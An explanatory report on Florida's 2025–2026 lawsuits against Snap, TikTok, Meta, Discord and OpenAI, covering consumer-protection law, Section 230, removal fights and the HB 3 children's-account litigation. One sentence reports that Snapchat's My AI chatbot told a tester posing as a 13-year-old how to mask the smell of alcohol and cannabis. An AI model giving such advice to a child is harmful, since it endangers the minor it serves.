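# The Florida attorney general's 2026 legal actions against technology platforms

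## The attorney general's powers and the sequence of actions

Since April 2025, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has pursued civil lawsuits against six technology companies: Snap, which runs Snapchat; TikTok; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; the gaming platform Roblox; the chat platform Discord; and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Uthmeier filed five of the suits and inherited the one against Meta. The state usually alleges that the company exposed children to harm and misled the public about the danger. Some of the suits also rely on HB 3, a 2024 Florida law that bars children under 14 from having accounts on certain social media platforms and requires a parent's consent for those aged 14 and 15. No court has yet tried most of the state's allegations about the companies' conduct.

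### The office

Governor Ron DeSantis appointed Uthmeier in February 2025 to replace Ashley Moody, whom he had appointed to Marco Rubio's Senate seat after President Donald Trump picked Rubio as secretary of state. Uthmeier had been the governor's chief of staff, according to WUWF's *Uthmeier takes the reins as attorney general* (2025). He had also been the governor's general counsel, in charge of litigation for the state's executive agencies. The appointment ran only to the end of Moody's term, so he was up for election in November 2026, with most of these cases pending.

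The attorney general heads the Department of Legal Affairs, which enforces the state's consumer-protection law when a violation extends beyond one judicial circuit. Local prosecutors handle the rest. The office also defends a 2021 Florida law that restricts how platforms moderate content. The law was still in litigation in June 2026, when a federal judge declined to rule for either side without a trial, according to Techdirt's *sb 7072* page.

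### What the consumer-protection law forbids

Most of these suits rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), a 1973 law that prohibits unfair, deceptive and unconscionable practices in "trade or commerce". That phrase covers offering any service or thing of value "by sale, rental, or otherwise", so a company cannot easily argue that the law doesn't apply because its app is free. In the complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's Office argues that users exchange money, data or both for ChatGPT.

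The act does not define "deceptive" or "unfair". It requires courts to give great weight to how the Federal Trade Commission and federal courts interpret the equivalent federal law, and the Florida Supreme Court adopted working definitions in a 2003 case, *PNR v. Beacon Property Management*. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. Omissions can be deceptive, as can false statements. In a typical claim of this sort, the state's suit against Snap alleges that the company markets Snapchat as safe for 13-year-olds while knowing how easily they can find pornography and drugs on it, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Takes Legal Action Against Snapchat*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office.

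A practice can be unfair without any misleading statement if it offends established public policy and is also unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers. In *Porsche Cars v. Diamond* (2014), a Florida appeals court said that the injury must be substantial, that benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it, and that consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it. The OpenAI complaint pleads all of these elements. A platform with parental controls can argue that families had the means to prevent the harm. The state would probably answer that a ten-year-old cannot reasonably avoid a product built to hold attention, and that parents cannot guard against dangers the company never disclosed.

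### What the state can do that a private plaintiff cannot

The attorney general can demand a company's internal records before suing, which a private plaintiff generally cannot do. FDUTPA lets the attorney general's department subpoena witnesses and documents once it has "reason to believe" that someone is violating the act. The recipient may ask a circuit court to narrow or cancel the subpoena, and the department may ask the court to enforce it. Anyone who hides or destroys records to avoid the investigation faces a penalty of up to $5,000 plus fees.

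Discord received such a subpoena on March 18, 2026, with documents due by April 9. According to The Capitolist's *Florida opens civil investigation into Discord over child safety concerns* (2026), the state wanted the company's marketing claims about safety, complaints from children and parents, its age-verification procedures, and figures on Florida's child users and the time they spend on the platform. The state sued Discord seven months later.

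In court, the department can seek an injunction against anyone who has violated the act or is likely to, and it can claim damages on behalf of consumers who never joined the suit. The judge may also freeze assets, appoint a receiver, restrict a defendant's future business or dissolve an enterprise. The legislature plainly had fraudsters in mind, but the power to restrict future business is also relevant to the OpenAI case, in which the state has asked a court to halt the company's model development.

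Private plaintiffs can also sue under FDUTPA. Anyone aggrieved by a violation can ask for an injunction, and a person who has suffered a loss can recover actual damages. Only the state can seek civil penalties. A private plaintiff who loses may have to pay the company's legal fees, but a company that defeats the attorney general can recover its fees only if the state acted in bad faith or had no arguable case.

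Under FDUTPA, the state must generally sue within four years of a violation, or within two years of the last payment in the transaction if that is later. The act also excludes claims for personal injury or death, which may be one reason the OpenAI suit adds negligence and strict liability to its consumer-protection counts.

### How penalties multiply

A willful violation of FDUTPA carries a civil penalty of up to $10,000. A violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The maximum is $15,000 for practices that victimize people aged 60 or over or people with disabilities, or that target military families. HB 3 sets a separate maximum of $50,000.

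Suppose a platform unlawfully opened 10,000 accounts for Florida children. If a court counts each account as one violation, the maximum penalty is 10,000 × $10,000, or $100 million, under FDUTPA and $500 million under HB 3. If the court instead counts misleading statements and finds 20, the FDUTPA maximum is $200,000.

The total penalty can therefore depend far more on how violations are counted than on the amount per violation, and the act's general penalty section does not specify how to count them. Other sections do. The section on discrimination by cable and video companies treats each person affected as a separate violation, and the section on cease-and-desist orders treats each day of continuing disobedience as a separate offense. A company could argue that the legislature knew how to count by the person and chose not to in the general section. The state could reply that each child's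 account is a separate unlawful transaction. Either way, FDUTPA penalties go into the state's general revenue, and families receive none of the money directly.

### Public nuisance and Section 230

Public nuisance is a much older claim. The plaintiff must show that the defendant's conduct unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the whole community, such as clean water or safe passage on a road. The usual remedy is a court order to stop the conduct and undo the harm. Florida's attorney general can bring the claim in the state's name, and the OpenAI suit includes it, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

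A nuisance claim is useful to the state because it does not require a misled customer. This matters when someone uses a chatbot to plan an attack, since the victims may never have used the product. However, some courts refuse to extend nuisance law to lawful products. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson on that ground, though its decision does not bind Florida courts.

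The companies' most familiar defense is Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided, and it overrides conflicting state law. If a user posts a video that encourages self-harm, the platform is generally not liable for the video, whether the plaintiff is a parent or a state.

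Meta and the states disagree about what counts as publishing. Meta argues that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay are editorial choices about how to present users' posts, so a suit over them amounts to a suit over publishing, according to WUSF's *Meta is fighting Florida's lawsuit targeting Facebook and Instagram* (2025). States respond that the company designed the features and wrote the safety claims itself.

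Courts elsewhere have reached different results on different facts. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that Section 230 overrides a Texas requirement that platforms monitor and filter content. The Nevada Supreme Court rejected Snap's Section 230 defense and let a suit over harm to children proceed, according to the Nevada Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ford Wins Major Court Victory*. Florida's deception claims look safer from Section 230 than its design claims, because a claim that a company lied about its own safety record has much less to do with what users publish than a duty to filter posts does. ChatGPT raises a separate problem because Section 230 protects services only for information that comes from someone else, and a chatbot composes its own replies.

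### The test for a temporary injunction

These cases can take years, so the state has asked for temporary injunctions, which bind a company while its case is pending. Florida courts ordinarily require four things from whoever asks:

- a substantial likelihood of winning the case;
- irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that money could not later repair;
- no adequate remedy at law, which usually means that damages would not be enough;
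- a benefit to the public interest.

Government plaintiffs can get injunctions more easily than private ones. When a public body sues to enforce a law that protects the public, Florida appeal courts have generally presumed irreparable harm and disregarded other possible remedies. FDUTPA also helps the state because it authorizes injunctions without mentioning irreparable harm. The attorney general's complaint against OpenAI still alleges both irreparable injury and the lack of an adequate remedy.

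The state must still show that it is likely to win. In August 2025 it asked for an injunction against Snap. The case was by then in federal court, where the test is similar but also weighs the harm to each side. Judge Mark Walker denied the request because HB 3 was probably unconstitutional and the state was therefore unlikely to succeed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025).

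### State court, federal court and removal

A defendant can move a case from state to federal court, a procedure called "removal," if the federal court has the power to hear it. The defendant files a notice, and the state court stops work on the case. A plaintiff who objects can ask the federal judge to "remand" the case, or send it back. Companies can often remove cases because they and the plaintiff are citizens of different states. But a state is not a citizen of any state for this purpose, so a company that Florida sues needs another basis for federal jurisdiction.

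OpenAI argued for federal jurisdiction by pointing to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that the complaint mentions. The state replied that it was suing only under Florida law and cited the federal act as one of several ways to show an unfair practice, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The federal court sided with the state, found that it lacked jurisdiction and sent the case back, Mealey's reported on September 10 in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Federal law generally bars appeals from such orders, so the suit will probably stay in state court.

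Snap argued that the case belonged in federal court because the company distributes anti-vaping and anti-smoking messages for the Food and Drug Administration and advertisements for the Department of Homeland Security. A federal statute allows those who act for federal officers to remove cases from state court, and Walker held that it covered Snap, while conceding that the relationship did not look like an obvious fit "at first glance".

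Both sides have good reasons to fight over whether a case is heard in state or federal court. In state court, the attorney general gets Florida's relaxed injunction rule and, on most questions, Florida appeals judges. In federal court, Snap drew a judge who had already blocked parts of HB 3. Federal cases can also move out of Florida. A separate privacy suit that the state filed against Meta in a Florida federal court in 2023 has stayed mostly with a California judge who oversees a large group of similar cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf* (2024). An attempt to remove a case to federal court also delays the state's case, even when it fails. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, and spent much of the summer arguing about which court should hear the case.

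### The actions in order

- April 2025: Uthmeier sued Snap under HB 3 and FDUTPA.
- August 13, 2025: Walker kept the Snap suit in federal court and refused the injunction.
- August 2025: The state appealed the refusal, as Ocala Gazette's *State appeals in Snapchat fight* (2025) reported on August 20.
- September 2025: The state urged the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, to return the Snap suit to state court, according to Minsky (2025), in *Fla. Urges 11th Circ. To Remand Snap Inc. Suit To State Court*.
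- October 27, 2025: A Pasco County judge refused to dismiss the Meta suit, which Moody had filed in December 2024.
- November 2025: An Eleventh Circuit panel let Florida enforce HB 3 while an appeal continued.
- Late 2025: The state sued Roblox.
- March 18, 2026: The state subpoenaed Discord.
- June 1, 2026: The state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.
- June 2026: The state sued TikTok, as Espy (2026), in *Florida AG sues TikTok, alleging violations of state child safety law*, reported on June 15.
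- September 2026: The OpenAI suit returned to state court.
- September 28, 2026: The state asked for an order halting OpenAI's model development, according to Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*.
- Early October 2026: The state asked a court to make Meta verify ages and curb addictive features, according to Law360's *Florida AG Seeks To Force Meta To Curb Addictive Features*.
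- October 15, 2026: The state sued Discord, as WLRN's *Florida AG Uthmeier files suit against Discord* (2026) reported that day.
- October 2026: Florida won an appeal ruling that lets it enforce HB 3's ban on accounts for children under 14.
- November 3, 2026: Uthmeier won election to a full term, as Soule (2026), in *Republican James Uthmeier wins Florida attorney general’s race*, reported.

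## Florida's law on children's accounts and the October 2026 appeal ruling

Several of these suits depend on whether Florida may enforce HB 3. On October 14, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit ruled that it may, at least for now. The court cancelled an injunction that two trade associations, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), had won in 2025. The judges found HB 3 probably constitutional and sent the case back to the trial court, which has not yet issued a final ruling.

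### Which platforms the law covers

HB 3 applies to only some of the apps that children use. Under Florida Statutes' *Social media use for minors* (2024), a site or app counts as a social media platform only if it meets all four of these tests:

- Users can upload content or see what other users post or do.
- At least 10% of its daily active users under 16 average two hours or more a day on it, counting only the days they use it.
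- Its algorithms analyze users' data to choose what to show them.
- It has at least one addictive feature: infinite scroll, push notifications, auto-play video, live-streaming, or visible counts of likes or shares.

A service that does nothing but carry email or private messages is exempt.

The usage test is the hardest to apply. A daily active user is someone in the United States who used the app on at least 80% of the days in the past year (292 of 365). A child who opens it every weekday but never on weekends reaches only about 71% and does not count. For an app less than a year old, the test uses the past month instead.

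An app with 50,000 daily active users under 16 meets the usage test if 6,000 of them (12%) average at least two hours a day. If only 4,000 (8%) do, HB 3 does not apply, regardless of the app's addictive features.

The test uses the share of an app's young users who are heavy users, so the size of the young audience makes no difference. An app with 100 daily active users under 16 meets the test if ten of them are heavy users, while an app with a million such users does not meet it if 90,000 are heavy users. The figures are national and held by the companies, so an outsider can't easily tell which platforms the law covers.

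### What a covered platform must do

HB 3 requires covered platforms to refuse accounts to Florida residents under 14 and to get a parent or guardian's consent before giving one to a 14- or 15-year-old. It does not restrict accounts for people aged 16 or over.

The law's ban covers children under 14, and its consent requirement covers those aged 14 and 15. Published descriptions sometimes get these ages wrong. *A federal appeals court upholds Florida's social media law* (Rohrer, 2026) puts the consent requirement at 15 and 16. *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier* (Branch, 2025), an earlier Eleventh Circuit opinion in the same case, at one point describes the stricter rule as covering children under 13.

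The platform must also close existing accounts that break these rules, including any account it classifies, when targeting content or advertising, as probably belonging to a child in the restricted age group. The user has 90 days to dispute the closure. If a child in either age group asks the platform to close their account, it must do so within five business days, or within ten if a parent asks. The platform must then permanently delete the child's personal information unless another law requires it to keep the data.

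HB 3 also has an unusual fallback provision that imposes a complete ban on accounts for 14- and 15-year-olds if a court blocks the parental-consent rule. Defeating only that rule would leave those teenagers with fewer rights than before, which gives challengers a good reason to attack the whole scheme at once.

Only knowing or reckless violations carry penalties. The attorney general's department can collect up to $50,000 per violation plus legal fees, and a court may add punitive damages for a consistent pattern of knowing or reckless conduct. HB 3 treats a violation as an unfair and deceptive practice under FDUTPA, but that act's exemptions, including the one for personal-injury claims, do not apply. A child can also sue through a representative for up to $10,000, within one year of when the child knew or should have known of the violation.

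The statute does not expressly require companies to verify ages, but the department's rules come close to doing so. As the dissent attached to Branch's opinion explained, a company willfully disregards a user's age if it should have suspected from the circumstances that the user was a child and then failed to carry out a reasonable check. A company has a defense if it uses a reasonable method to verify the age of everyone who accesses the platform. This is formally optional, but with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation, few large companies would choose to go without it. The rules allow any commercially reasonable method, an anonymous check by an independent company, or a method that governments or businesses regularly use. For parental consent, the platform must verify the adult's age and identity and establish that the adult is the child's parent.

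### From the first complaint to the stay

NetChoice and CCIA sued in October 2024, shortly before the law took effect, according to MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions*. They argued that HB 3 violated the First Amendment, that it was too vague, and that federal law overrode it. They asked for a preliminary injunction only on the First Amendment claim and did not oppose the rules on closing accounts at a family's request.

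The groups' first attempt failed because of standing, the requirement that a plaintiff show the challenged law injures it. A trade association can rely on an injury to one of its members, so the groups had to show that HB 3 probably applied to at least one member's platform. After a hearing in February 2025, Judge Mark Walker found that they had not shown this, refused the injunction and dismissed the complaint. The groups quickly filed a new complaint and a new request for an injunction. The two sides then exchanged some evidence, including depositions (sworn interviews) of three of the groups' witnesses.

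While that request was pending, Florida sued Snap under HB 3. It then argued that Walker should stand aside under *Younger v. Harris*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision that discourages federal courts from interfering with certain state proceedings. Walker refused because the federal case was already well under way when Florida sued Snap. He now found that the groups had standing, and on June 3, 2025, he blocked the state from enforcing the contested parts of HB 3.

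The injunction protected every platform, including those outside the two trade groups. Later that month, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. CASA* that federal courts generally lack the power to issue universal injunctions like this one. Branch noted that Walker's order would have needed narrowing even if Florida had lost its request for a stay.

In Florida's appeal, No. 25-11881, 26 other states and the District of Columbia joined a brief led by the State of Utah (2025) supporting Florida. NetChoice presented the trade groups' case in its *Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025). TechFreedom (2025), a technology policy group, supported the trade groups, as did civil-liberties organizations and the Wikimedia Foundation in ACLU and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2025).

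On November 25, 2025, an Eleventh Circuit panel voted 2-1 to stay the injunction, so Florida could enforce HB 3 while the appeal continued. Judge Elizabeth Branch wrote for herself and Judge Barbara Lagoa, and Judge Robin Rosenbaum dissented. A stay depends mainly on whether the party requesting it has made a strong showing that it will win, and whether it would suffer irreparable harm without the stay. The majority held that a state suffers irreparable harm whenever a court stops it from enforcing its laws. Rosenbaum replied that a state has no legitimate interest in enforcing an unconstitutional law. Their disagreement about harm therefore depended on whether HB 3 is constitutional, which the judges addressed in three steps.

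### Does the law restrict speech?

Florida argued that HB 3 regulates contracts. States have always limited the contracts that children can make, and Florida said an agreement to open an Instagram account is such a contract. The state added that any burden on speech results from the platforms' own choices, because a company that removes the addictive features can sign up as many children as it likes.

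Neither Walker nor any of the appeals judges accepted this. The government can apply general economic rules to businesses that deal in speech, but a rule aimed specifically at them triggers First Amendment review. Branch reasoned that HB 3 determines who may speak, and who may read what others post, on some of the most important forums for public discussion. The October panel also found that the law implicates the First Amendment, according to *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (White, 2026).

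Rosenbaum, dissenting, thought the burden was more direct. In Rosenbaum's view, joining a platform is an expressive act because it gives a person access to an audience that may exist nowhere else. Rosenbaum also considered a platform's decisions about who may join and whether people may post under false names to be editorial choices. The state has to justify a law more carefully if it restricts speech directly rather than as a side effect of regulating conduct.

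### Is the law content-neutral?

A law is "content-based" if it restricts speech because of the speech's subject or message. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such laws, which means they presume the law is unconstitutional and require the state to prove that it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored. States rarely meet this standard. A content-neutral law faces only intermediate scrutiny, so the classification often decides the case.

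The trade groups argued that HB 3 targets websites for their "social" subject matter. They pointed out that Hulu and Disney+ also use features such as auto-play, yet HB 3 does not cover a streaming service whose users can't post or see one another's activity. Walker ruled for the groups overall but disagreed on this point. He said that social speech can be about anything, so a rule about social platforms does not single out a topic.

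Branch agreed and compared HB 3 to a ban on portable signs, which restricts a form of speech whatever is written on the sign. If Disney uploaded a show to a covered platform, a young child could not watch it there through his or her own account. The same show would remain available on Disney+, so only the way the child receives it would change.

Rosenbaum found the comparison unconvincing because a ban on children using message boards might restrict one form of speech, while HB 3 excludes them from posting, commenting, liking and messaging. The dissent treats the law's definition of a platform as a proxy for content, because HB 3 applies to sites where members of the public talk to one another but not to sites where professionals supply the material.

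In October 2026 Judge Kevin Newsom sided with Walker and Branch. "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected by HB3," he wrote, according to The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026). Trump's media company owns Truth Social, so the example is a good answer to any suggestion that Florida favors one political viewpoint. It is a weaker answer to Rosenbaum's dissent, which objects that Florida singled out ordinary people's posts, because both sites consist largely of such posts.

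HB 3's wording probably helped the state here. In August 2025 Justice Brett Kavanaugh listed eight federal trial-court decisions that had blocked state social media laws of this kind. Branch pointed out that the judges in the other seven cases had found the laws content-based. Mississippi's law, for example, refers to material that promotes self-harm or online bullying. HB 3 lists design features, mentions no harmful topics and makes no exceptions for news or sports.

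### Does the law burden too much speech?

Under intermediate scrutiny, a law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The state does not have to choose the least restrictive option. Walker and Branch agreed that Florida has a substantial interest in limiting young children's use of addictive features, and Rosenbaum was willing to assume that the interest was important. The three disagreed about whether HB 3 goes too far in pursuing it.

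Walker began his injunction opinion with children's own rights. "Youth are people, not mere people-in-waiting or extensions of their parents," he wrote, according to MediaPost. He thought the closest precedent was *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred registered sex offenders from social media.

Branch considered the North Carolina law much broader than Florida's, which still lets children join platforms that have no addictive features, look at social media without an account, or use a parent's account. Rosenbaum replied that the covered platforms require an account to post, so a child without one can read but can't speak.

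Children's ability to read a site without logging in may be less secure than Branch assumed, because of how HB 3 defines an "account holder." The definition includes a resident whom the platform identifies by a "unique identifier" while that person is using the site, and websites commonly assign such identifiers to visitors who have not logged in. If a court applied the definition literally, a child who was only browsing might count as an account holder, and HB 3 would restrict much more than the majority described.

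Branch also rejected Walker's view that a platform could not offer children a version without the addictive features if adults still had them. Under Branch's reading, a version with none of those features is not a "social media platform" under the statute, so children may have accounts on it. By the same logic, a version that did not use personal data to select content would also fall outside HB 3, because a platform must meet all four tests. If later courts follow this reading, a company can keep its youngest users by offering them either version.

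Walker also doubted that the usage test identifies addictive platforms. Some children may spend more than two hours a day on an app because they enjoy the conversation, and whether the law covers a platform can change as its audience does. Branch saw that changing coverage as an advantage, since a platform that loses its young audience is no longer restricted. She left the choice of two hours, instead of one or three, to the legislature.

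The October panel similarly emphasized that HB 3 applies only to platforms that attract heavy use by children and combine algorithms with at least one addictive feature, White reported. The panel concluded that the law would probably survive intermediate scrutiny.

### Parents' choices

Parents can already limit screen time, block apps and supervise accounts, and the trade groups argued that Florida was not entitled to decide that these tools were inadequate. Walker agreed that the state should first teach parents about the risks and show them how to use the controls. Branch answered that the legislature had found parental controls were not working. The majority thought Florida could reasonably doubt that another tool or a publicity campaign would help when parents were not using the tools they already had.

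Rosenbaum relied on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in that case that a state does not support parents' authority by imposing its own ban and letting them lift it. HB 3 lets only the parents of 14- and 15-year-olds lift its ban. A mother who approves of her 13-year-old's Facebook account and checks it regularly can't stop Facebook from deleting it.

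The majority replied that *Brown* applied strict scrutiny because it concerned a content-based law. That is a fair legal distinction, but it does not answer the practical objection about the 13-year-old. Rosenbaum suggested that Florida could instead require companies to make parental controls available on devices or home networks. Such controls would restrict less speech but would leave the state with the problem that led it to pass HB 3, since many parents might not turn them on.

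The consent rule is another difficulty for Florida. If the features are dangerous enough to justify restricting speech, it is odd that a 14-year-old can use all of them with a parent's consent. Rosenbaum, dissenting, took this as a sign that the law does not really serve its stated purpose, and also noted that infinite scroll, auto-play and live-streaming work on many sites without an account. Branch responded that platforms make these features more effective for account holders by using the data they collect from them. In any case, intermediate scrutiny mainly targets laws that restrict too much, and it does not require the state to solve the whole problem at once.

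### Adults' privacy

A company may have to check the adults on its platform to identify the children. NetChoice calls HB 3 an "ID-for-Speech" law and argues that it forces people to hand over personal data before they can read or post lawful material. It also says the law could expose children to new dangers, because a large store of their data would attract hackers and predators.

Walker's injunction did not depend on this argument. Branch considered it anyway and accepted that age verification burdens adults' speech, but thought the burden was modest. The majority relied on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify ages. The justices applied intermediate scrutiny and treated government identification and transaction records as legitimate ways to verify age.

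Rosenbaum gave two reasons why the Texas case was different. First, it concerned sexual material that states may lawfully keep from children, whereas HB 3 restricts access to all kinds of content, including political and religious discussion. Second, people who have to prove their age will usually reveal their names, which could discourage those who want to criticize the government anonymously.

In the dissent, Rosenbaum also raised the possibility that officials would learn who owns particular accounts. HB 3 lets the attorney general's department share information from an active investigation with other government bodies when this furthers its duties. Rosenbaum asked what would stop Florida from telling immigration authorities that an account critical of the Trump administration belonged to a foreign student.

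The risk is narrower than the example may suggest. Routine age checks send data to the platform or its contractor, and the department would hold such records only if it collected them during an investigation. Personal information also stays exempt from public-records requests after an investigation ends. However, the statute sets no deadline for the department to destroy the records it collects, and Branch's opinion does not address this. Companies could reduce the risk by using the anonymous age checks that the rules permit.

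### The evidence on heavy use and harm

The November 2025 majority accepted that minors are especially susceptible to addictive features but cited no study. Branch described only one piece of the state's evidence on those features in any detail, the material on how platforms use personal data. Published research gives some support to both Florida and its critics.

Riehm and colleagues (2019), in *Associations Between Time Spent Using Social Media and Internalizing and Externalizing Problems Among US Youth*, analyzed a survey that followed 6,595 Americans who were 12 to 15 when it began. Those who used social media for more than three hours a day were more likely to report mental health problems a year later. According to the US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory on the subject, such heavy users faced about double the risk. By contrast, Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between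 adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analyzed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being.

Both findings can be true, since a small average effect may hide serious harm to a minority. Neither study could show that social media caused the harm. A National Academies committee that reviewed the literature in 2023 did not find enough evidence to conclude that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

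Two studies from 2025 followed younger children, close to the ages that HB 3 covers. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata and colleagues) tracked 11,876 children for three years from about age ten. When a child's social media use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be higher the following year. Higher symptoms did not predict more social media use later. This makes it less likely that the link arises because unhappy children turn to social media, although an observational study can't exclude other causes, such as trouble at school.

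Xiao and colleagues examined compulsive screen use separately from time spent on screens in *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health in US Youths*. Among 4,285 children, those whose use was highly or increasingly compulsive had roughly two to three times the risk of suicidal thoughts or behavior. Total screen time at the start of the study did not predict either.

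HB 3's usage test measures hours, so the last result gives some support to Walker's objection that two hours a day does not prove addiction. It also supports the legislature's decision to focus on features that may encourage compulsive use. None of these studies tested what happens when a state takes children's accounts away, which would be the most direct evidence of whether HB 3 works.

### What Florida won in October 2026

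The October decision was unanimous, unlike the stay. Some headlines overstated its immediate effect, since Florida had been free to enforce HB 3 since November 2025. But the stay had only suspended Walker's injunction, which a loss on appeal could have revived, and the October decision vacated it.

The appeals court's ruling on the preliminary injunction did not finally uphold the law. A judge considering a preliminary injunction predicts who will win, often from limited evidence, and the appeals court corrected Walker's prediction. The lawsuit now returns to federal court in Tallahassee, White reported. Walker will have to follow the appeals court's legal reasoning, but the trade groups can try to gather more evidence about who the law affects and how age checks work in practice.

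The groups also have arguments that the injunction did not involve. Walker refused to dismiss their suit in October 2025, and CCIA (2025) said the ruling would let it pursue both its First Amendment claim and its claim that HB 3 conflicts with federal privacy law. Winning the privacy claim could defeat parts of HB 3 even if HB 3 is content-neutral and well tailored.

This case concerned only the validity of HB 3, and no company was found to have broken the law. On the same day, the Eleventh Circuit sent the state's separate enforcement suit against Snap back to state court.

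NetChoice said on October 14 that it was evaluating its options, according to The Straits Times. It could ask the Eleventh Circuit to rehear the case, or it could ask the Supreme Court to review it. A petition to the Supreme Court is ordinarily due within 90 days, which would be by January 12, 2027, unless a rehearing request or an extension moved the deadline. Justice Kavanaugh, at least, might be receptive, since he wrote in 2025 that Mississippi's law was probably unconstitutional. But he voted to leave that law in force during the litigation, and the trial judge considered it content-based.

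### The rulings on Georgia and Texas

The day after the Florida decision, the Eleventh Circuit also ruled for Georgia. Georgia's law requires platforms to verify all users' ages and obtain a parent's consent for anyone under 16, and limits the use of minors' data for advertising. It is more lenient than HB 3 toward children under 14 because their parents can give permission. Newsom again wrote the opinion but gave a different reason for rejecting NetChoice's case, as Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) explained.

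NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a law as a whole, not only as it applies to one company. The Supreme Court made such challenges harder in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). A challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones, which requires evidence about everything the law covers. NetChoice named well-known members such as Meta, Reddit and YouTube but did not list all the members that Georgia's law affected. The panel therefore had too little information to make the comparison.

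Georgia won because of a gap in its opponent's evidence, so the ruling is weaker support for the merits of age restrictions than the Florida decision. An individual company can also still argue that Georgia's law is unconstitutional as applied to its own service.

Two other parts of the Georgia opinion could matter in Florida. The trial judge had found the phrase "commercially reasonable" too vague as a standard for age verification. The panel rejected that finding because NetChoice had never argued it, and did not decide whether the phrase is clear enough. Florida's rules use the same phrase, and the challengers to HB 3 did claim vagueness in their complaint. The panel also held that Section 230 does not protect platforms from Georgia's advertising limits, because those limits govern what the companies themselves do with minors' data. Florida could use similar reasoning to defend its claims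 about product design, although a court might consider infinite scroll more closely connected to publishing users' posts.

The law is less settled in the Fifth Circuit, which on October 28, 2026, ordered a rehearing in a Texas case about the state's power to regulate online services. Its decision will not bind courts in Florida, but if it conflicts with the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning, the Supreme Court will have a stronger reason to review one of these laws.

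## The suits against Snapchat and TikTok

Two of the state's suits allege violations of HB 3 itself. Uthmeier sued Snap on April 21, 2025, in Santa Rosa County, and TikTok on June 15, 2026, in St. Lucie County. Both suits also accuse the company of deceiving parents in violation of FDUTPA, and the TikTok suit adds a public nuisance count. By early December 2026, no court had decided whether either company had broken these laws. The parties in the Snap case had disputed which court should hear it for most of its first 18 months.

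### The apps as the state describes them

Snapchat is mainly an app for sending photos and short videos that disappear after viewing. It has four of the five addictive features listed in HB 3, all except live-streaming, according to the *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2025). Two of its feeds scroll endlessly and play videos automatically, it sends notifications day and night, and it shows how often users have reposted a video. The state objects most strongly to Snapstreaks, which count the consecutive days on which two users have sent each other photos or videos. The app warns users when a streak is about to end, and Snap charges a fee to restore a lost one.

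Most of the dangers the state describes come from other people. Snapchat suggests new contacts, some of whom may be adult strangers, and its map can show a user's location in real time. Disappearing messages also leave the police with less evidence. The state cites a man from Navarre, in Santa Rosa County, who was sentenced in 2023 to 20 years in federal prison for using Snapchat to obtain sexual images from seven girls in exchange for e-cigarettes, alcohol and marijuana. Snapchat's built-in chatbot, My AI, is another concern. A *Washington Post* columnist tested it soon after its 2023 launch with an account registered to a 13-year-old, and it gave advice on masking the smell of alcohol and cannabis.

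TikTok has all five addictive features, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Injunctive and Declaratory Relief, Civil Penalties, and Other Statutory Relief* (2026). The state focuses on the "For You" feed, an endless stream of videos chosen by an algorithm. TikTok records what each person watches, skips, likes and shares, then shows them videos that have held the attention of people with similar habits. The state cites an internal document showing that 19% of users aged 13 to 15 were on the app between midnight and 5 a.m. in 2022.

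In both suits, the state uses the same passage to blame social media for a national mental health crisis among teenagers. That is a stronger conclusion than the National Academies committee drew in 2023. To win under HB 3, the state has to prove that the law covers the app and that the company knowingly or recklessly allowed the accounts, but it does not have to prove any injury.

### Whether HB 3 covers the app

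Both apps plainly select content by algorithm, have at least one addictive feature and let users see other people's posts. Proving that they meet the usage test is harder, because the companies hold the figures.

The trade groups' lawsuit against HB 3 puts Snap in an awkward position. After Walker dismissed their first complaint for lack of standing, the groups added allegations that Snapchat let children under 16 open accounts without parental permission and used recommendation algorithms and push notifications, according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Order Snap To Comply With Florida Social Media Restrictions*. A Snap executive also told a federal court in a sworn declaration that "Snap is likely covered by the law," and Florida quoted that statement when it sued Snap.

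The word "likely" leaves Snap some room to dispute whether the law applies, and the state's public complaint contains no figures on heavy use of Snapchat. But Snap would still have to explain why its executive thought the law probably applied.

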